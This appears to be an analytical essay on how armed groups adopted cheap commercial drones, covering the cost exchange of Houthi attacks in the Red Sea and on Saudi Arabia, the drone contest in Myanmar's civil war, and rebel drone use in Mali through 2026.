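The usual argument about the Red Sea is that the Houthis were spending thousands while their enemies spent millions. One unsigned online briefing, *Actor Brief* (2026), puts a Houthi drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and describes the missiles that stop it as costing several million dollars each. The source is a weak one, and outsiders can only guess at what a drone costs when the Houthis mould the body and import the rest. The figures are still good enough for a rough calculation. Take $2 million as the lowest price that could count as "multi-million":

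- Against a $50,000 drone, the defender spends 40 times as much as the attacker.
- Against a $20,000 drone, the defender spends 100 times as much.
- If the defender fires two missiles at each drone to be safe, the ratios double to 80 and 200.

A hundred drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each cost the Houthis $2 million to $5 million, while stopping them all with one $2 million missile each costs $200 million.

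A navy would still be right to fire a $2 million missile at a drone. If the drone has an even chance of hitting its target, the missile is worth its price whenever a hit would do more than $4 million of damage, and a hit on a loaded tanker or a warship could easily do that.

The cost to shipping is harder to express as a ratio because the Houthis spend nothing when a ship turns away before they launch. A shipowner takes the longer route when the extra fuel, wages and time cost less than the extra insurance and the risk to the crew. Suppose the detour adds $1 million to a voyage. A thousand diverted voyages would then cost shipping companies and their customers $1 billion, as much as 20,000 drones at the higher price of $50,000 each. Shooting down nine drones out of ten does not remove this cost, because owners still have to consider the one that gets through. Most of the companies and consumers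 around the world who bear the cost have no part in the war, which gives the Houthis influence well beyond the states they are fighting.

The Houthis have also shot down as many as 25 MQ-9 Reapers, large American surveillance and strike drones worth about $30 million each, or more than $750 million in total. They mostly used the 358, a missile Iran developed to hit this kind of aircraft. Fabian Hinz of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Drop Site News that the Reaper was designed for skies with little air defence, while the Houthis had some, partly inherited from the old Yemeni army and partly supplied by Iran.

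### What the bombing achieved

Israel and the United States began striking the Houthis during the Gaza war, and the heaviest American campaign ran from March to May 2025. It ended in a truce whose terms neither side has published. Some US officials say the Trump administration believes the Houthis gave in. The Century Foundation argues that the group came close to fighting the United States to a standstill, and points out that the US Navy lost two F-18 fighters when ships manoeuvred to avoid attack. Both accounts could be partly right, since the truce ended the fighting between the United States and the Houthis, but the Houthis kept attacking Israel until November 2025. The Maritime Executive called those later attacks sporadic and ineffective.

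The best-documented damage was to ports and leaders. Strikes on the Red Sea ports wrecked equipment for unloading ships, and in 2025 forces in southern Yemen intercepted prefabricated Chinese cranes that smugglers were trucking north as replacements. An Israeli air raid that year killed most of the Houthis' civilian government. Less is known about how many launchers and workshops survived, and the best evidence is the group's later behaviour.

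The strikes on the ports, together with the US decision in January 2025 to designate the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation, led many shipping companies to send their containers to Aden instead. The 44 containers seized in August 2025 had been bound for Hodeidah, the main Houthi port. The bombing may therefore have harmed the group's supplies more by diverting them to its opponents than by destroying weapons. The Century Foundation warns that such gains tend to be temporary, because Houthi and Iranian managers switch to another route when one closes.

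The United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the Houthis' main supplier, on 28 February 2026. France and its allies sent warships to the Red Sea in March, and *Actor Brief* judged that they reduced the Houthi threat without removing it. The National (2026) reported that the Houthis waited about a month before joining the war, then held back after a truce in April. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where the smuggling route begins, as under sustained bombardment. When Yemeni government forces stopped a boat from the port on 27 March, they found copper wire and medicines but, as far as anyone knows, no missile parts. Since local assembly needs imported components at every level, a long interruption ought to have weakened the Houthis.

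### The war of 2026

By the autumn the Houthis were fighting their most damaging campaign against Saudi Arabia. In July Saudi aircraft bombed Sanaa's airport to stop a plane bringing a delegation back from Iran, according to DeCamp's *Yemen's Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman* (2026), published by Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American wars. The Houthis responded by firing ballistic missiles at Abha airport in southern Saudi Arabia, and on 20 July they declared an embargo on Saudi shipping. Three days later they said they had struck two Saudi tankers, according to Offshore Engineer's *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea* (2026). In August an attack on a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship killed four crew members. Yemen's transport ministry blamed the Houthis, who had not claimed the attack when MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea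 Attack* (2026) was published.

Early in September the Houthis fired dozens of missiles and drones at Saudi energy sites and wounded at least 73 people, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Yemen truce unravels as Houthis attack Saudi Arabia and ground fighting intensifies*. A ground offensive that month captured the rest of Yemen's Red Sea coast.

The Houthis announce more strikes than Saudi Arabia confirms. *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Reuters list published by The Straits Times, separates claimed attacks from confirmed ones. The Houthis claimed to have attacked Riyadh airport on 15 days between 19 September and 19 November. Saudi authorities acknowledged at least four attacks there, all in one week of October, and put the combined death toll at 18. The Houthis also claimed to have hit several refineries, but Saudi Arabia has confirmed none of those attacks. A drone attack shut the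 main pipeline to the Red Sea in September, but Saudi authorities blamed Iraqi militias. On 19 November a missile struck a Riyadh skyscraper belonging to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

Saudi Arabia has one of the world's most expensive arsenals, but it "appeared helpless" against the barrages, Mcneil (2026) wrote in *Why Saudi Arabia has struggled to defend itself* for the Associated Press. Saudi officials told The Wall Street Journal that the country was running low on interceptors, the missiles used to shoot down other missiles and drones, according to i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia running low on interceptors to defend against Houthi missile strikes* (2026). The military was moving its batteries to protect palaces and energy sites, and had asked Pakistan for help. Experts interviewed for CBS News's *Saudi Arabia spends billions on its military* (2026) also blamed geography and changing Houthi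 tactics. As the cost exchange suggests, defences that had reportedly stopped the 17-drone raid of June 2021 could not keep up with months of attacks.

By the end of November the Houthis were negotiating with Saudi Arabia much as a government would. A spokesman for the Saudi-led coalition said the war could end "tomorrow" if they came to the table (Reuters, *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis sit at negotiation table*, 2026). The next day the Houthis announced a seven-point ceasefire proposal that would reopen airports and seaports in both countries, lift the blockades and allow Yemen to export oil freely to pay public salaries (Hürriyet Daily News, *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Riyadh had not replied, and the two sides were still exchanging fire.

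The Houthis fought this campaign after months of bombardment at Bandar Abbas, but they may have been firing stockpiled weapons. The National Resistance Forces say, citing the crew, that the dhow captured in June 2025 had already made the same trip twelve times in eighteen months. If those loads were similar to the last one, thousands of tonnes got through before the war with Iran began. Deliveries may also have resumed after the April truce. The campaign is good evidence that the Houthis can outlast a supply interruption of some months, but it doesn't show how they would manage without Iran for several years.

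### An inversion or an armed proxy?

How much the Houthis rely on commercial technology depends on the weapon. Their ballistic and cruise missiles are the clearest case of a state arming a proxy, since Iran designs them and supplies the guidance and motors. The Type 358 missiles that brought down the Reapers also fall into this category. Ballistic and cruise missiles did most of the confirmed damage in 2026, including the deadliest strikes on Riyadh airport and the strike on the skyscraper. Drones in the same barrages probably helped by using up interceptors, but the weapons that hurt Saudi Arabia most owed the least to commercial technology.

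The simpler drones come much closer to an inversion. The Houthis make the bodies and buy many of the parts on the open market, and by 2025 they were importing machinery to make more of the other parts themselves. They use these drones routinely and in large numbers, and in ten years Saudi Arabia has not found a defence it could afford to keep using. The designs are Iranian, so the Houthis' own achievement is in producing and using the drones. That still counts as full adoption, since many groups have received weapons from a sponsor without learning to build them.

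The Houthis used largely Iranian weapons in the Red Sea campaign, but by attacking merchant shipping they exploited a weakness that existed without Iran's help. Shipowners respond to small risks, and navies cannot eliminate the risk at a bearable cost. An armed group with only home-assembled drones could probably have frightened some ships away from the coast, but it could not have kept up the same pressure over such a large area or reached Israel.

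The Houthis run ports, pay officials and hold more territory than they did a year ago, which gives them far more money and room to build than most armed groups have. Iran's own missiles, meanwhile, depend on parts from 16 other countries and territories, according to Conflict Armament Research. The commercial market that lets an armed group assemble drones also lets a heavily sanctioned state build missiles to give away. Because the Houthis can assemble drones from commercial parts, stopping Iranian shipments would limit what they can fire at Riyadh long before it stopped them making drones.

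## Myanmar: a resistance lead and how the army closed it

Unlike the Houthis, who have Iran's backing, Myanmar's resistance groups had no state sponsor. They bought crop-spraying and camera drones, largely with donated money, and taught themselves to drop bombs from them. By late 2023 they were using the drones to capture bases the army had held for decades. The army then bought the same kinds of drones in larger numbers, jammed the resistance's drones and got China to restrict their supply. By February 2025 it was carrying out more drone strikes than its opponents.

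Much of the evidence comes from two studies. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold 2026), a report for the London School of Economics, divides the war up to mid-2025 into three phases. Resistance groups first used drones to get a rebellion going, then to seize territory, and from 2024 the army struck back with its own drones and Chinese and Russian help. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) combines event counts with 17 interviews, which its analyst Su Mon Thant conducted between March and May 2025. She spoke to resistance members, journalists, independent analysts and soldiers who had joined the civil disobedience movement against military rule. She lists no interviewees loyal to the army, so what she learned about its equipment came mostly from people who had turned against it.

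### Drones in place of rifles

On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, and within two months its security forces had killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests. Thousands of young people then took up arms and formed local militias called People's Defence Forces, many of them tied to the National Unity Government, a shadow administration that includes members of the ousted government. Some joined forces with ethnic armies that had fought for autonomy in the border hills for decades. The army had about 350,000 personnel, by Arnold's figure, while the new militias had few rifles and at times almost no ammunition.

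Drones were easier to get. People in the countryside already knew Chinese agricultural drones, and anyone could order one online and bring it in from Thailand or China. The first reported resistance drone strike took place in Pale township, in the central region of Sagaing, in December 2021, ten months after the coup.

A former long-distance bus driver who calls himself Ta Yoke Gyi told Reuters in 2024 that his unit, the Angry Bird Drone Rangers, began by scouting with small DJI drones. It then spent four or five months testing larger ones that could carry bombs, with help from videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Some organisations, such as Shar Htoo Waw, specialised in training other groups and sharing designs.

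With drones, lightly armed fighters could attack checkpoints and outposts that they could not have approached on foot. Roadside bombs still caused most of the army's casualties in these years, according to Arnold, but drones kept soldiers under a steady threat from above that they had never faced before. ACLED found that groups without munitions sometimes flew unarmed drones over bunkers to maintain that threat. Videos of the attacks spread on social media and brought in recruits and donations. Su Mon Thant told Deutsche Welle that the new militias' drone skills also won them respect and cooperation from the larger ethnic armies, which had the rifles.

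By mid-2023 the army had given up some rural areas and withdrawn into fortified towns and along the main roads. The militias could rarely follow it there because they had few mortars and no artillery, and the shadow government had not managed to combine small local units into larger ones.

### Operation 1027

The offensive that changed this was named after its starting date, 27 October 2023. Three ethnic armies known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance (the Arakan Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army) attacked together across northern Shan State, which borders China. All three were well organised and had largely stayed out of the war because of ceasefires with Myanmar's army. They had spent months buying agricultural drones from Chinese shops, and People's Defence Force members experienced in drone fighting joined them.

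Arnold estimates that their drones dropped more than 20,000 bombs, while Min Aung Hlaing, the army's commander, said over 25,000. Both figures are rough, and Min Aung Hlaing had reason to blame a new weapon for his army's defeat. But even the lower figure implies a much larger campaign than the Islamic State's, which peaked at around 100 bombing attacks a month. The rebels watched a base with drones, bombed its artillery and defences, and then sent in infantry. They captured about 150 outposts in a month. In Kayah State, another resistance force took the town of Shadaw without a firefight, according to ACLED.

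ACLED's event counts show little of the resistance's drone use, because ACLED records drone strikes during a ground fight as part of the battle. It recorded just over 130 drone strike events by resistance groups in January 2024, around the high point of their campaign.

Other groups followed the alliance's example, and in the first eight months of 2024 the resistance took nearly a hundred towns. One of them was Lashio, where the rebels captured a regional military command for the first time in Myanmar's history. Arnold cites a BBC estimate that the army had stable control of only 21% of the country by the end of the year.

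Resistance groups also flew one-way attack drones deep into army territory. In April 2024 they attacked an airbase and the military headquarters in the capital, Naypyidaw. In November they sent 24 drones against an airbase and an infantry division near the town of Meiktila and damaged two light transport aircraft. That operation took almost a year to plan, and they lost a total of a dozen drones in the trials and the attack. Such raids embarrassed the generals but never became frequent enough to ground the air force.

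Drones were one of several causes of these victories. Three years of fighting had worn the army down, and the alliance's three members coordinated unusually well. They also used artillery and mortars captured at one base to attack the next. Drones gave them a way to bomb fortified hilltops from the air, which they had lacked.

### Why the army was slow

The army had armed drones before its opponents did, so it lacked neither knowledge of the technology nor access to it. It imported about a dozen Chinese CH-3 drones around 2014 and later bought an armed version, which it first used against the Arakan Army in January 2020, nearly two years before the strike in Pale. It flew hundreds of drones at a parade in March 2022.

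The army's existing air power was part of the problem. Its jets and helicopters could bomb almost anywhere, and the resistance had little that could shoot them down, so a small bomb from a crop-spraying drone seemed to add nothing. This attitude is common in organisations whose older methods still work. The army used its few military-grade drones mainly for reconnaissance, and *Too Little, Too Late*, a Stimson Center study by Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung (2025), reports that perhaps four of the original CH-3s still worked.

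The army also bought its equipment centrally, so a battalion under attack from drones had to wait for plans to change in the capital, while a resistance unit could crash a drone and order a different one the next month. Favouritism probably made this worse. A former major told Reuters that commanders had often owed their posts to it, and another analyst described a period when the army promoted officers without suitable field experience.

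The army had some jammers between 2021 and 2023, and they could work. In November 2023, during Operation 1027, one of them disrupted a resistance drone carrying a bomb over the border town of Muse. The drone fell on a monastery, destroyed it and injured a novice monk. As in Mosul, there were not enough countermeasures to cover all the places that needed them.

### Copying the resistance

Morgan Michaels, a Myanmar specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Reuters that "Operation 1027 and the way that drones were used" was a "wake-up call". Min Zaw Oo, who runs a think tank in Myanmar, said the army started buying thousands of Chinese commercial drones at the beginning of 2024. Arnold describes an initial batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones around mid-2024. Resistance fighters who spoke to Reuters had so far seen only a handful of the drones at a time at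 the front.

Matching the resistance was cheap for a government with oil and gas revenue. At the $3,000 to $6,250 that resistance groups paid for an agricultural drone, the whole batch would have cost between $6 million and $19 million. Chinese suppliers had sold the army about $267 million in weapons in roughly the first two years after the coup, according to a UN estimate that Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung cite.

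In July 2024 the army set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare in Naypyidaw to write doctrine and train units. It put an army general in charge because the aim was to get large numbers of small drones to soldiers in the field. China helped with purchases, training and production. Russia supplied surveillance drones and probably advice based on its war in Ukraine.

The army may also have copied the resistance's drone designs. In October 2024 it attacked a headquarters of the Karen National Liberation Army, an ethnic armed group near the Thai border, with one-way attack drones whose design matched ones the resistance had long made. Fighters told ACLED that the army was imitating them, but both sides may have taken their plans from the same outside source, probably in China.

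The army could also combine its drones with weapons that the resistance did not have. Reconnaissance drones with thermal cameras found targets at night for jets and artillery, and lower-level commanders gained the right to request air strikes directly. An analyst from Tactical Raptor, a group that monitors military equipment, argued in DMG's *On drone warfare and military trends in Myanmar* (2025) that surveillance drones were more dangerous to the resistance than attack drones. The analyst thought little of the army's homemade drones and attributed its advantage to money, foreign suppliers and jammers. The army carried out 1,134 air strikes with aircraft in the first five months of 2025, compared with 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023.

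### Jammers and a closed border

During 2024 the army distributed Russian and Chinese jammers in bulk. By mid-2025 it had upgraded jammers at almost all its major bases, according to a soldier ACLED interviewed, and troops carried portable units in the field. The jammers protected bases and the main supply roads but did not stop resistance drones everywhere. Larger forces such as the Kachin Independence Army, in the far north, could often cope. A small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jamming and returned to fighting on the ground. Jammers alone could not hold a base. At Falam, in the western state of Chin, the last garrison kept its jammers on while jets bombed around it, but the attackers captured the base with small arms.

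The army's government also asked China to stop drones and their parts from reaching the resistance. ACLED dates the request to September 2024, and Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026) reports that Myanmar's police chief made a similar appeal at a security conference in China in September 2023, before Operation 1027. China began restricting exports of such dual-use goods in November 2024. If the earlier date is also right, China did not act for more than a year, until the army had lost Lashio and Beijing feared that the government might collapse.

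An expert told ACLED that an agricultural drone cost the equivalent of about $3,000 in 2023 and about $6,250 by 2025. ACLED attributes the rise to the controls, closed border crossings and the falling value of the kyat, Myanmar's currency. A weaker kyat should not by itself raise a dollar price, so groups that collected money in kyat probably faced an even steeper increase.

The controls slowed the resistance's purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them, Zachary Abuza told Deutsche Welle. He said resistance buyers had switched to buying parts, some from the electronics malls of southern China, and had started looking in other countries.

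Slowing the resistance's drone purchases still helped the army because China kept selling to the army. Su Mon Thant described resistance groups trying to get two drones in three months while the army could order a thousand at once. China had far more leverage over the resistance than Spanish police and DJI had over the Islamic State, whose buyers could turn to shops in many countries. China makes most of the world's civilian drones, shares a long border with Myanmar and had sided with the army.

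### When the army overtook

In January 2024 the resistance carried out 130-odd drone strike events and the army five or six. In February 2025 the army was ahead for the first time, with nearly 50 events to the resistance's fewer than 40. Counting from Operation 1027, the army's adoption lag was about 16 months. Iraqi units had taken about four months to copy the Islamic State's bombing drones.

By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strike events by the army and over 2,100 by the resistance. The army's strikes killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. The true civilian share may be somewhat lower, because Su Mon Thant's interviews suggest that local media miss many deaths among resistance fighters.

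The resistance's strikes began to fall early in 2024, months before China restricted exports and before the army's new jammers were widespread, so these two measures, the usual explanation, do not account for the initial drop very well. A truce that China brokered in northern Shan State in January 2024 stopped the fighting there until June and probably explains part of the drop. ACLED's counting rules may also explain some of it. Jamming and the export controls better explain why the resistance did not return to its earlier rate of strikes in 2025.

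### How much of the recovery was due to drones

In 2025 the army retook a series of towns in Shan and Kayah states and reopened roads to China and Thailand, but it did not regain most of the land it had lost. Drones arrived at around the same time as three other changes that could also explain these gains.

Conscription is the largest factor in the army's recovery. The army began enforcing a draft in February 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had taken in 70,000 to 80,000 recruits, according to Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025). That was more than half of the army's total strength that year, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated at about 134,000. In October 2025 resistance fighters held the village of Pazun Myaung, in central Myanmar, for a week against artillery, drones and repeated waves of infantry before they withdrew. They said that some of the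 advancing soldiers appeared to be threatened at gunpoint by their own commanders. The army had also replaced many of its less capable officers, and its units now had time to rest.

Ceasefires took some of the army's strongest opponents out of the war. The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army signed one in January 2025 and later returned Lashio, so the army reversed its biggest loss through negotiation. China brokered the deal after reportedly detaining the group's commander.

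China also put pressure on ammunition supplies. It closed border crossings, cut electricity and internet connections and told the United Wa State Army, a powerful ethnic force on its border, to stop selling weapons to other groups. The Ta'ang National Liberation Army said in December 2025 that a lack of ammunition and money had forced it to accept a ceasefire. The army had retaken the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw from the group two months earlier. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* attributed their fall primarily to China's support for the army. RSIS's *Myanmar*, a review of 2025 by researchers in Singapore, gives more credit to ethnic armed groups that sided with the army.

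Comparing regions helps a little to separate the effect of the army's drones from that of Chinese pressure. According to DMG's interview, the army used drones regularly in northern Shan and Kachin but rarely in Chin. It regained the most important ground in northern Shan, but Chinese pressure was also strongest there, so the gains could be due to either or both. Kachin is a better test because the Kachin Independence Army resisted Chinese pressure and kept fighting. In December 2024 it attacked the town of Bhamo and quickly took the airport, among other sites. The army then used drones with night-vision and thermal cameras, and the advance slowed almost to a halt. Jets also bombed the attackers, but Bhamo is the clearest evidence that the army's drones made a difference without the help of a ceasefire.

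Drones probably mattered more to the resistance's victories in 2023 and 2024 than to the army's recovery. The resistance had no other way to bomb a fortified base, whereas the army already had aircraft and artillery, which its drones made more accurate. The army's most useful purchase may have been the jammers, which weakened the resistance's drone force. The army still needed conscripts to garrison towns.

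### The contest in 2026

The army kept its lead into 2026. *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026) reports that Myanmar Peace Monitor, a group that tracks the conflict, counted 55 drone strikes between 1 January and 25 February and attributed 40 of them to the army. Twenty-six of those 40 hit civilians, camps for displaced people, hospitals or schools.

The army had also adopted other hobby aircraft. It used paramotors, which are paragliders with an engine, to bomb villages its ground troops could not reach. The Guardian (2026), using ACLED's data, reported two such incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025. There were 69 incidents involving gyrocopters, small rotor aircraft that fly faster and further than paramotors, in all of 2025 and 74 in the first four months of 2026.

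Sources differ on when resistance groups began using FPV drones controlled through a thin optical cable, which have no radio link to jam. Arnold found no shift to these drones even during 2025 and blamed a certain complacency. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, wrote in August 2025 that the groups had already adopted them. Both could be right if a few units were trying out the drones while most groups had not switched.

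On 10 September 2026, resistance forces attacked Tada-U airbase with six cable-controlled drones. The base shares a site with the international airport of Mandalay, Myanmar's second city. The state broadcaster said that security forces had intercepted all six drones and that the attack had damaged no aircraft or runway, according to Xinhua's *Airport in Myanmar's Mandalay attacked by drones* (2026). The attackers released video of drones diving at hangars that housed Russian-made Yak-130 jets. A Burmese-language analysis by DVB (2026), an exiled Burmese broadcaster, found that the footage cut out as the drones hit protective nets across the hangar entrances. DVB thought the blasts had almost certainly damaged at least one jet, but the video does not show that they destroyed any.

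The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a net that stops a drone a few metres from a jet could be described as an interception. Either way, the airport closed for two days, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar airport shut after rebel drone attack* (2026).

Attacks on helicopters may do the army more harm. It can supply many of its isolated garrisons only by air, and its ageing Mi-17 transport helicopters have to land at predictable places. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) traces drone attacks on them in three regions since 2024. The independent analyst who wrote it is moderately confident about the pattern but has little confidence in any single damage claim. Two days after it appeared, *Rebel FPV Drone Struck Russian-Made Mi-17 Belonging to Myanmar's Military Junta* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported another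 hit. If the losses continue, the army may have to abandon outposts, even if its jets keep bombing as often as before. Air strikes on resistance-held areas in the east and west killed 49 people in late November.

The two sides were still copying each other's methods. In September the Arakan Army used electronic warfare to bring down army drones around a besieged base in the central region of Magway, including heavy drones carrying food and ammunition to the garrison, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reported that the army turned to FPV drones near the Thai border in November. It had lost many infantrymen there, and Thailand had complained about stray shells landing on its territory.

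The army is trying to repeat with Thailand what it achieved with China. In July Thai police seized four FPV drones at a parcel company in the border town of Mae Sot. In August Myanmar's new army chief went to Bangkok to ask for a crackdown on arms smuggling. On 29 November Min Aung Hlaing, who became president after an election widely condemned abroad, asked Thailand's prime minister in person to stop drones crossing the border, Radio Free Asia reported. His request, two years after China tightened its controls, suggests that the Thai route remained important.

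The resistance's new drones have not yet given it a second lead over the army. Only six were used at Tada-U, compared with the thousands of bombs dropped in late 2023, and the army already had nets in place against them. However, the army's jammers do not work against drones steered by cable. If resistance groups can buy enough of these, the army will have to find another defence for hundreds of bases.

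## Mali and the Sahel: drone skills carried over from Ukraine

One rebel group in Mali, a West African country on the southern edge of the Sahara, says that Ukrainians trained it to fight with drones, whereas Myanmar's resistance groups mostly taught themselves. Mali's government buys large armed drones from a Turkish company, and Russian troops support it with their own attack drones.

Mali's civil war began in 2012. Soldiers led by Assimi Goïta seized power in coups in 2020 and 2021, then turned from France to Russia for military help. Russia first sent the Wagner Group, a mercenary company. Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under the Russian defence ministry, had replaced it by 2025 and now has about 2,500 men in the country.

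They face two main opponents. JNIM (Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and also fights in neighbouring countries. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led movement that has sought independence for northern Mali. The two have fought each other but are now allies. Further east, Islamic State West Africa Province mainly fights Nigeria's military.

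### From a failed drop to a campaign

Mali's government had armed drones before the rebels did. It received its first Turkish TB2s, which are large military drones, in December 2022, according to The Sentry's *Who Is Responsible for Mali's Air War?* (2026). JNIM's first recorded drone attack came in September 2023, when a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, neither of which exploded. This account comes from ACLED, as reported in the Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026).

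Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, cites an International Crisis Group analyst who thinks government drones did enough harm to armed groups to push them into using drones themselves. JNIM has also imitated the look of government strike videos in its propaganda.

JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026, and the separatist FLA and its predecessors carried out another 48, according to ACLED data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues published. Islamic State West Africa Province has used attack drones 15 times since 2024.

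Most of JNIM's drone attacks are recent. ACLED counted 89 uses of drones by the group up to the end of 2025, 69 of them attacks, according to *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dutch Caribbean News. If ACLED has not revised its figures for those years, JNIM carried out about 118 attacks in the first ten and a half months of 2026, or roughly 11 a month, compared with fewer than six a month in 2025. Noude (2026), in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*, gives a higher figure of about 80 strikes for 2025, also from ACLED, but it probably includes flights that were not attacks.

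JNIM still carries out far fewer drone attacks than Myanmar's resistance, but it uses drones routinely and over a wide area. In April 2025 a JNIM one-way attack drone killed five soldiers in Togo, and in June another strike injured more than 30 recruits at a training centre in Mali. In *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel*, Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) found that JNIM was the only armed group in Africa with a sustained drone campaign in three countries. They judged that it had moved beyond experimenting because it often used drones to watch or bomb a position while its fighters attacked on the ground.

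The separatists first used one-way attack drones in July 2024, at Tinzaouaten, a town on the Algerian border. *What Were the Reasons and the Consequences of the 25 April Attacks?* (Nasr, 2026) reports that more than 50 Wagner fighters died there. JNIM also fought in the battle, and the death toll does not show how many the drones killed. The battle's larger effect may have been on the Russians' later decisions, since Nasr thinks fear of another such defeat influenced them in 2026.

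### What the Ukrainians taught

Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, the FLA's spokesman, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained the separatists in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later the group's drone team, Unit 6, attacked at Tinzaouaten. In September 2024 Ramadane had said that the group obtained its own drones and trained a team during those months, and had denied receiving drones from Ukraine. The two accounts are compatible if the Ukrainians taught for a month and the separatists then obtained the drones and trained the team themselves.

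It is hard to tell how much the course sped up the separatists. Myanmar's militias also took ten months from the coup to their first reported drone strike, without any known foreign instructors. The FLA's later choice of equipment is better evidence of a Ukrainian connection. By October 2025 it was using drones controlled through optical cables, which the war in Ukraine had made common. Most of Myanmar's resistance groups had not yet switched to them. But both sides in Ukraine use such drones, and the separatists could have copied them from videos.

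On 2 November 2026, Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected accusations by Mali and Niger that Ukraine "supports illegal armed groups". It said neither country had produced credible evidence since breaking off relations with Ukraine, according to Federalna's *Ukrajina odbacila optužbe Malija i Nigera o podršci naoružanim grupama* (2026).

After the battle at Tinzaouaten, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence agency told a Ukrainian broadcaster that the rebels had received "all the necessary information they needed" from Kyiv, according to ABC News' *Mali cuts diplomatic ties with Ukraine*. Mali broke off relations within days. CNN's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, September 2026) reported that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA. Two Ukrainians told CNN that the team trained fighters and helped run operations but did not fight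 on the front line, and one of them claimed to have helped capture the northern town of Kidal in April 2026. In October, allAfrica's *Ukraine Allegedly Supporting Mali Militia* (2026) noted that Deutsche Welle had not verified this.

Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish who from Ukraine had helped the FLA, whether JNIM had benefited from the training, or where the groups bought their drones. The FLA told them that Ukrainians had not been directly involved in its operations, which contradicts what the operators told CNN.

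The training probably happened, because the separatists acknowledge it even though this helps Mali's government portray them as foreign proxies. Ukraine also has a clear motive, since it openly attacks Russian forces in Africa and sank a Russian warship in a Libyan port on 22 November. The evidence that Ukrainians help direct attacks is weaker and comes mainly from what the operators told CNN. Neither claim proves that Kyiv ordered the work, but the intelligence spokesman's remark is hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial.

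### JNIM and the Islamic State's trainers

JNIM could have learned from its allies. Colonel Hussein Ghulam, who had been linked to the FLA's drone operations, joined JNIM in mid-2024, and Dass thinks he probably improved its drone skills. Milnes and Lyammouri note that nobody has formally verified his current role. The timing supports this explanation only loosely, because JNIM had already tried to bomb from the air in September 2023 and its attacks became frequent only in spring 2025.

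That increase came soon after the two groups began negotiating an alliance in early 2025. Nasr says they exchange equipment and expertise, which would make the alliance a more plausible source of JNIM's drone skills than a single defector. But JNIM could also have improved through practice, and Noude found no source that directly linked the improvement to Ukrainian training.

Milnes and Lyammouri also suggest that JNIM may have used offline AI models to help adapt its drones. For most of the paper they present this as a possibility, based on what groups have done in other conflicts, but their conclusion treats it almost as established. They describe no device, document or witness that shows JNIM using such a model.

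The Islamic State's transfer of drone skills is better documented. UN experts reported in July 2025 that 13 of its trainers had come from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help the local branch, Islamic State West Africa Province, obtain, assemble and use drones. The branch carried out its first armed drone attacks in December 2024, using four drones carrying grenades. It may have started experimenting with drones in 2022 or 2023, so the trainers probably helped with an existing project.

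Yet the group with the best-documented foreign trainers has carried out the fewest drone attacks, while JNIM, whose training is the least certain, has carried out the most. Ties to other armed groups may help predict which groups adopt drones, but here they do not explain how much each group used them. Access to equipment could explain part of the difference. Nigeria strictly controls imports of civilian drones, although smugglers get around the controls. Daily Maverick (2025), by contrast, describes drones on sale in ordinary West African shops for farming and filming events. JNIM also has experienced fighters and territory across several countries, and its drones support ground attacks it was already carrying out.

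### The offensive of April 2026

On 25 April 2026 JNIM and the FLA attacked together across several regions of Mali. They took several towns, including Kidal, which the army and Wagner had captured in November 2023. A suicide car bomber killed the defence minister at his home near the capital, Bamako. Russian troops negotiated their withdrawal from Kidal and two other towns.

The attackers released videos of drones diving at Russian vehicles. One shows an airfield strike that narrowly missed a jet but hit three men whom the attackers identified as Russians. That month the FLA also attacked the northern base of Aguelhok, which had jammers. Analysts quoted by ADF Magazine (2026), a publication of the US military's Africa Command, inferred that the drones may have been cable-controlled, like those that Myanmar's army cannot jam.

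Corey-Boulet and colleagues call drone skills developed in Ukraine a major factor in the rebels' resurgence and say that cheap drones have ended the government's air superiority. Nasr gives more weight to the alliance, saying that simultaneous attacks stretched Malian and Russian forces too thin to hold every front and that most of the rebels' weapons are conventional. His explanation better fits the main events of the day, because a car bomb killed the minister and the rebels gained Kidal through negotiation. Drones made it riskier for the Russians to move vehicles and aircraft between the fronts, so they probably worsened the troop shortage.

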